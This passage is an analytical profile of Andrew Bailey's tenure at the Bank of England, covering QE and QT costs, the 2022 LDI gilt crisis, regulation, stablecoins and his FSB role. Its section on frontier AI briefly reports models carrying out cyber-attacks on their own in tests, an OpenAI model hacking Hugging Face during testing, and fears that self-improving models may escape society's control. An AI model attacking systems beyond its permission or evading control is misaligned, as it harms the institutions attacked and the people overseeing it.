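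This time the committee raised Bank Rate when inflation was 3.5%, before the knock-on effects appeared, whereas in 2021 it had waited until inflation passed 5%. The decision was easier in some ways, because Bank Rate was already high enough to restrain the economy and no furlough scheme was obscuring the state of the labour market. In the Bank of England's *Interest rates and Bank Rate* (2026), Bailey said the rise was unlikely to be the last unless the conflict ended. The MPC had made no further decision by 5 December, with one meeting left in the year.

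### Why the bonds now cost money

Higher interest rates have also made QE expensive. The Bank pays Bank Rate on the reserves it created to buy gilts, while most of the gilts pay a fixed and much lower rate. If the gilts yield 1% and Bank Rate is 4%, the Bank loses £3 a year on every £100 of gilts. At those rates, the £150 billion of purchases approved in November 2020 would lose about £4.5 billion a year.

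When Bank Rate was close to zero, the same arrangement made a profit, which went to the Treasury. The Treasury now covers the losses, under an indemnity it agreed in 2009. The Lords committee correctly warned in 2021 that QE made the public finances more vulnerable to rate rises.

Quantitative tightening (QT) reverses QE. The Bank stopped replacing maturing gilts in February 2022 and began selling others in November, soon after its emergency gilt purchases that autumn. Selling also produces a loss, because a gilt that pays 1% is worth less once new ones pay 4%. A £100 gilt of this kind with ten years left would sell for about £76, so the Bank would lose £24 immediately.

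If the Bank kept the gilt, it would still lose money: £3 a year for ten years, or £30 in all. Money paid later costs less in today's terms, so at an interest rate of 4% those ten payments are worth about £24 today, the same as the loss from selling. Keeping the gilt turns out cheaper than selling if interest rates fall and more expensive if they rise. Bailey, Lombardelli and Ramsden (2026) told the Treasury Committee in a letter that the pace of sales makes little difference to the lifetime cost, but that holding gilts for longer exposes taxpayers to more risk.

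### The argument over bond sales

The calculation assumes that the Bank can sell gilts without moving the market, which critics doubt. Carsten Jung (2025), a former Bank economist at the think tank IPPR, said the programme had put "unnecessary pressure" on gilt yields and wanted active sales to stop. Bank staff estimated in August 2025 that QT had raised ten-year yields by 0.15 to 0.25 percentage points, which is modest but expensive for a government that borrows hundreds of billions of pounds a year. The next month the MPC slowed QT from £100 billion a year to £70 billion, and the Bank changed the mix of gilts it sold because demand for long-dated ones had weakened.

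Bailey defended the policy in *The Times* in June 2026, writing that QE had protected jobs and that selling the gilts would give the Bank room to intervene again in a future crisis. He said the Treasury had paid the Bank about £108 billion since late 2022, after receiving nearly £124 billion from it in earlier years (Wise, 2026, *Bank of England's Bailey defends bond-selling policy against critics*). He called the overall cost of QE and QT "broadly neutral" and said it was "a misconception" that slower sales would prevent losses.

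Bailey was right about slower sales, at least on the Bank's own losses, but the "broadly neutral" claim is harder to justify. The payments are continuing, and the Bank has put the programme's cost to taxpayers at £125 billion, according to a headline linked from Lyon (2026), *Bank of England's Bailey defends bond sale programme*. Bailey and his deputies weigh this against their estimate that QE and QT together saved the government £50–125 billion on its borrowing. Only the top of that range would cancel the cost. Even at a net cost, QE may have been worthwhile because it supported jobs and growth in a crisis.

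Three months later the Bank partly met its critics' demands by ending sales of long-dated gilts. It told the Chancellor, John Healey, that it planned to sell £20 billion of shorter-dated gilts a year, and published the correspondence as *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding QT* (2026). Government borrowing costs fell that day, but the MPC had also held Bank Rate, so the fall does not show exactly how much the sales had been adding to those costs.

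Total sales barely changed from the £21 billion planned for the previous year, but the type of gilt did. After a further exchange of letters in November, EconoTimes' *U.K. Cuts Bank of England Asset Purchase Facility Ceiling to £482.4 Billion* (2026) described the plan, under which the Bank will keep £120 billion of its longest gilts to back banknotes. The Bank pays no interest on banknotes, so these gilts need not lose money each year. It aims to run down the other £362 billion by the end of 2034.

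The Bank may also sell gilts to the government instead of to investors, if the Treasury agrees. New Zealand's central bank already does this. Such sales would avoid putting pressure on the gilt market but would tie the Bank's operations more closely to the government's debt management.

### Who should control the Bank?

The Lords committee had raised this danger in 2021. It found that many people thought the Bank was using QE to finance the government's deficit, and it feared that ministers might press the Bank to keep rates low because rises had become so costly. But successive chancellors have publicly supported the Bank's independence, and the MPC raised rates 14 times despite the cost. The peers also wanted to keep the Bank independent, and in 2023 they proposed a narrower remit and a review by Parliament every five years.

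Reform UK, led by Nigel Farage, wants more drastic change and has promised to save "tens of billions" of pounds by halting QT and ending interest on the reserves that banks hold at the Bank. Halting QT would save little over the life of the gilts, while ending the interest would save a great deal but work like a tax on banks, which could pass it on to customers. If the Bank paid no interest on any reserves, the MPC would also have less control over interest rates, because banks would accept almost any return above zero on their spare cash.

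Farage has called Bailey "useless, hopeless and failing". The journalist Ian Tucker (2026) reported in *‘Captured by crypto’* that Farage did not deny he would try to cut short a sitting governor's term if he became prime minister. Robert Jenrick, his party's Treasury spokesman, wants more people from the private sector and fewer academic economists in key roles at the Bank, to encourage "greater diversity of thought". The Lords committee had asked for similar diversity, without linking it to a change of government.

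A government could substantially alter the MPC without changing the law on independence, because it appoints eight of the nine members. By Tucker's count, if an early election produced a new government before August 2027, all nine seats, including Bailey's, would come up for appointment during that parliament. Charlie Bean, a former deputy governor, warned that markets would have less trust in a governor appointed amid political controversy, and that asset prices could react immediately. Andrew Tyrie, a former chair of the Treasury Committee, wants Parliament to have a veto over the choice of governor. The committee had no such power when it approved Bailey in 2020.

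## Financial stability at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board

In the last week of September 2022, the price of long-dated gilts fell so fast that the Bank of England started buying them, days before it had planned to start selling. The trigger was the "mini-budget" of 23 September, in which the Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without an independent forecast of their effects. Liz Truss, then prime minister, announced her resignation on 20 October and has since blamed the Bank.

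### How pension funds nearly broke the gilt market

When interest rates fall, the pensions a defined-benefit scheme has promised cost more in today's money. In liability-driven investment (LDI), a scheme protects itself by holding gilts, which gain value when rates fall. Many schemes also wanted to own shares and other assets with higher returns, so they borrowed to buy more gilts than they could otherwise afford.

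Suppose an LDI fund has £30 of capital and borrows £60 to buy £90 of gilts. Its leverage, the ratio of gilts to capital, is 3. If gilt prices fall by 20%, the fund still owes £60 but has £12 of capital left.

| | Gilts | Debt | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £90 | £60 | £30 | 3 |
| After a 20% price fall | £72 | £60 | £12 | 6 |
| If it then sells £36 of gilts | £36 | £24 | £12 | 3 |
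| If it gets £12 of cash instead | £72 | £48 | £24 | 3 |

To get its leverage back to 3, the fund has to sell half its gilts or find £12 of new cash. A price fall of a third would wipe it out.

Most pension schemes were solvent, because higher rates had also reduced the value of the pensions they owed, but they needed cash within days. Small schemes often shared a pooled LDI fund, and many could not sell other assets in time to top it up. The funds sold gilts, which pushed prices down further and forced more sales.

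The yield on 30-year gilts rose from below 4% on 22 September to about 5% on 28 September. A rise of one percentage point cuts the price of such a gilt by roughly a fifth. Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that several funds would probably have started winding up the next morning if the Bank had not acted. Winding them up could have brought £50 billion of long-dated gilts to a market that normally traded £12 billion a day.

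The Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion of gilts a day for 13 working days, or up to £65 billion in total, but bought about £19.3 billion. Yields on long-dated gilts fell by about a percentage point on the first day, since funds now had a buyer of last resort. By mid-January 2023 the Bank had sold all the gilts it had bought, at a profit of more than £3 billion.

On 11 October, with the pension industry asking for more time, Bailey told an audience in Washington that the funds had "three days left" to sort out their positions. The pound fell. He had good reasons for a firm end date: the Bank was raising interest rates to fight inflation, and an open-ended guarantee would have given funds little reason to reduce their borrowing. But announcing it so bluntly in a nervous market was risky. The purchases ended on schedule on 14 October, but Truss sacked Kwarteng the same day and his successor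 soon cancelled most of the tax cuts, so nobody knows whether the market would have coped without those changes.

### Truss's case against the Bank

Truss argues that the Bank missed the danger in LDI. She wrote in 2023 that she had not appreciated what a "delicate tinderbox" it was, and that Treasury officials had not warned her or Kwarteng. She also objects to the Bank's timing. On 22 September 2022, the day before the mini-budget, the MPC confirmed that it would reduce its gilt holdings by £80 billion over the next year, partly through sales. Investors learned within two days that both the government and the Bank would add to the supply of gilts.

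The Bank replied that it had examined LDI in 2018, and that the price moves of 2022 far exceeded anything it or the funds had prepared for. The Pensions Regulator oversaw the schemes, and most pooled funds were based in Ireland or Luxembourg. In August the Bank had also published its provisional plan for gilt sales, so little of the September announcement was new.

Bank staff later estimated that forced selling by LDI investors caused at least half of the fall in gilt prices. This supports Truss's claim that LDI made the crisis much worse, but something had to set off the forced selling. Cunliffe calculated that the four-day rise in 30-year yields was more than twice the previous record since 2000. Even if forced selling caused half of that rise, the other half would roughly match the old record. The pound also hit an all-time low against the dollar on 26 September, which LDI can't explain.

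Truss's criticism about the missed risk is better supported. Bailey was a member of the FPC when it examined LDI in 2018, and he ran the FCA, which regulated the British firms managing many of the funds. In March 2023 the FPC called for LDI funds to be able to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, a standard it could have pressed for years earlier. The fund in the example above would fail that test if it held 30-year gilts.

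### Silicon Valley Bank UK

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed after a run on Friday 10 March 2023. Customers of its separate British subsidiary withdrew about £3 billion that day, and the Bank of England said it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency. Deposit insurance covered only £85,000 per customer, and many start-ups kept their payroll money there. Over the weekend HSBC emerged as a buyer, so the Bank used its resolution powers to sell it the subsidiary, which held about £6.7 billion in deposits, for £1. Customers had full access to their money on Monday, and taxpayers paid nothing. HSBC later booked a gain of about $1.5 billion, so it got a bargain, although it had only a weekend to look for hidden losses. Under Bailey, the Bank quickly dropped its insolvency plan when a better option appeared, and it handled the sale by the method he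 had used at Dunfermline.

### How much regulation?

In February 2025 Bailey denied that there was a trade-off between financial stability and economic growth. The Financial Policy Committee made the same case in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025), arguing that investors in a stable system accept lower returns for taking risk, which makes borrowing cheaper and long-term investment easier to fund.

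Bailey defended ring-fencing, which makes big banks keep their high-street business separate from their investment banking, and told MPs that the country could not compromise on basic financial stability. Supporters of deregulation think the rules that followed the 2008 crisis went too far. In spring 2025 the heads of four large banks asked Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, to abolish ring-fencing. They said it made it harder for them to support the economy and was redundant now that the authorities had other ways to deal with a failing bank. Reeves said that July that regulation in too many areas was "a boot on the neck" of business.

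Bailey did accept looser capital requirements. In December 2025 the Financial Policy Committee, which he chairs, lowered its benchmark for banks' capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending* described this as the first reduction since the 2008 crisis. A bank with £13 of capital can support about £93 of risk-weighted assets at 14%, and £100 at 13%.

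Bailey went further at the Mansion House, the Lord Mayor of London's residence, in July 2026. Britain's potential growth rate had fallen from about 2.8% a year before the financial crisis to 1.3% since, and he said complaints about regulation deserved attention. Bailey (2026) said in *Growth and regulation* that the Bank was "very much open to simplifying and adjusting regulations where needed". Hunt (2026) led with that remark in *Bank of England governor opens door to ‘simplifying’ financial rulebook*.

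The rest of the speech was more cautious. Bailey criticised what he called the "lump of capital" fallacy, the assumption that banks have a fixed amount of capital and can lend more only if regulators require less of it. Profitable banks can build capital by retaining earnings, and large British banks were making a return of 15.4%. At that rate, a bank with £13 of capital that kept half its profits would have about £14 a year later, enough to support £100 of assets under the old benchmark.

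A week earlier he had also rejected the idea of exempting government debt from the leverage ratio, which limits a bank's total assets relative to its capital, however safe those assets are. In the Bank of England's *FSR press conference transcript July 2026* (2026), he says he knows of no country that exempts government debt and that doing so would be inconsistent with international rules.

Bailey's principles have changed less than his tone. He still thinks growth depends on stability, and he wants to judge each rule by whether it achieves its purpose. But his 2025 claim that there is no trade-off between growth and stability was too strong. If the Financial Policy Committee could safely cut capital requirements to help growth, the old requirements must have held growth back to some extent.

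### Stablecoins

A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed value, such as £1. In July 2025 Bailey warned that stablecoins could draw deposits out of banks and leave them with less money to lend. He preferred "tokenised" deposits, which are ordinary bank deposits in a form that can move on the same kind of digital ledger. By October he was saying it would be wrong to oppose stablecoins on principle.

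The Bank has since proposed rules for sterling stablecoins that become widely used for payments. An early version, in November 2025, would have limited each person to £20,000 of any one coin, which the industry thought would drive business abroad. Bailey's two main conditions for new forms of money are that a pound must be worth the same in every form and that a completed payment must be final. He expects digital money to be useful if it meets them. For example, a buyer could set up a payment that goes through only when the goods arrive, which might reduce fraud and late payment.

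### Chairing the FSB

Bailey led the Financial Stability Board's (FSB) committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation before he became the Board's chair. The FSB (2025) confirmed him as chair in June 2025 for a three-year term from 1 July. His term as Governor of the Bank of England ends on 15 March 2028, three and a half months before his FSB term does. He would have to give up the chair early or serve the last few months after leaving the Bank.

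The Financial Stability Board brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its recommendations have no legal force, so Bailey can only persuade members to change their own rules. He faced a similar limit at the FCA, where he complained that only Parliament could change the regulatory perimeter.

Bailey set out three priorities in his first letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, according to the FSB's summary (2025): better surveillance of the financial system, action on the main risks to stability, and a more effective FSB. Much of the risk that concerned him was outside banks, as it had been in the gilt crisis. Private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies, has grown quickly, and outsiders can't easily see who has borrowed or how much. Bailey also leads a task force to fill gaps in the data on non-banks, starting with borrowing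 in government bond markets. Stablecoins were another early concern, because people can use them across borders while each country regulates them separately.

In October 2025 Bailey said the FSB would spend less time writing new policies and more time getting members to carry out those they had already agreed (FSB, 2025). The FSB delivered an interim review of how well members were doing so, a progress report on cross-border payments, and a study of how to monitor the use of AI in finance. In June 2026 it published twelve draft "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* (2026) reported that the final version was due later that year.

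The Financial Stability Board's output under Bailey has so far been mostly reports and drafts, which is normal for an advisory body but makes his chairmanship hard to judge. The clearest disappointment is cross-border payments. The G20 set targets years ago for making them cheaper and faster, and in November 2025 Bailey told its leaders that progress was slow.

### Frontier AI and cyber-attacks

Bailey has warned that criminals will use AI to attack the financial system and that investors will lose heavily on AI companies. The first danger became urgent for him in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. According to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026), he said regulators had to understand the implications quickly. In September he told a City of London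 Police dinner that his first reaction to the advances had been "one of those OMG moments", City AM reported. He said that nothing since had changed his mind, and called for more specialist expertise in fighting financial crime.

Bailey gave his most careful account of AI's cyber risks in July, in a reply to the Treasury Committee's chair. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) wrote that frontier models, the most capable available, had carried out cyber-attacks on their own in tests, but that this did not prove they could reliably break into well-defended targets. He said the strongest models were expensive to run at scale, only trusted partners had access to them, and people seemed to be using them mainly to find and fix flaws. He did not expect those limits to last, partly because models that anyone can download would catch up.

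Frontier AI could disrupt banks even without an attack. If it uncovers far more software flaws, banks and their suppliers will have to install fixes much faster, and a rushed fix can take a system down. Many banks also rely on the same few technology companies, so one failure could affect them all at once.

Bailey raised the risks of frontier AI with the G20 in a letter dated 28 August 2026. He wrote that these risks "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). He asked governments to prioritise support for the safe release and use of new models (FSB, 2026). He wanted financial firms to be able to recover quickly from a cyberattack, and to make sure their main technology suppliers could too.

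He had been more specific at the Mansion House, where he said that public authorities in different countries should coordinate tests of frontier models before wide release, and that the operators of critical infrastructure should then test them too. He added that firms should be able to rebuild their systems from scratch, known as "bare metal" recovery.

At the end of September Bailey raised a broader concern, that the most advanced AI models were helping to improve themselves and might become harder for society to control. Ingham (2026), in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, reported that he wanted "rigorous model testing" before and after release. He thought formal regulation might follow but was the wrong place to start. Testing is a sensible first step, but it protects people only if someone can hold back a model that fails, and neither the Bank nor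 the FSB has that power.

The sharpest published disagreement was about the Bank's own cyber defences. Connor Axiotes wrote in the *Daily Mail* in July about an OpenAI model that had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. According to Investment International's *Bank of England governor rebuffs cybersecurity aspersions but calls for international alignment*, he claimed that the Bank's security was less sophisticated than Hugging Face's and that a rogue model could easily get into any high-street bank. In *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey (2026) called the claim about the Bank "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous". He said the Bank had the right expertise and investment, but he would not describe its defences in detail for security reasons, so outsiders can't check who is right about the Bank. Bailey had already told MPs that he was considering whether the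 current standard for commercial banks' recovery from an attack was high enough.

### Borrowing for the AI boom

Bailey expects AI to raise long-run growth, as electricity and the internet did. At the Mansion House he said the benefits could take years to appear, because businesses need time to work out how to use a new technology. In a Zurich lecture in November 2026 he said AI investment was already helping the British economy. But he warned that this investment could threaten financial stability if investors had overestimated the returns, profits came late or the public lost trust in the technology, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026).

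Debt makes such disappointments more dangerous because investors who have borrowed to buy shares may have to sell to repay their loans if prices fall, much as the LDI funds did. In the August letter, Bailey warned that investors were borrowing more to buy shares while prices were high and a few large companies dominated the market.

The companies are also borrowing heavily. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. Trouble at one company can then spread quickly to another.

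The Bank expected the largest cloud computing companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) put this total at about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. With chipmakers and data-centre operators included, the industry was borrowing more than the British government. The Bank thought this demand for money might be raising interest rates for other borrowers.

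The BBC reported in *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* (2025) that today's big AI companies generate cash, unlike many companies in the dotcom bubble of the late 1990s. This makes a wave of bankruptcies among them less likely, but their shares could still fall a long way.

Bailey has asked for much less action on this risk than on cyber-attacks. He wants closer monitoring and better data, but has proposed no limit on borrowing for AI. The FPC also lowered its capital benchmark for banks in the December 2025 report that warned about AI share prices. It argues that British banks are strong and that the main dangers lie elsewhere in the financial system. But banks lend to hedge funds and other investors that use borrowed money, and the FPC has warned that forced selling by those investors could pass losses back to the banks.
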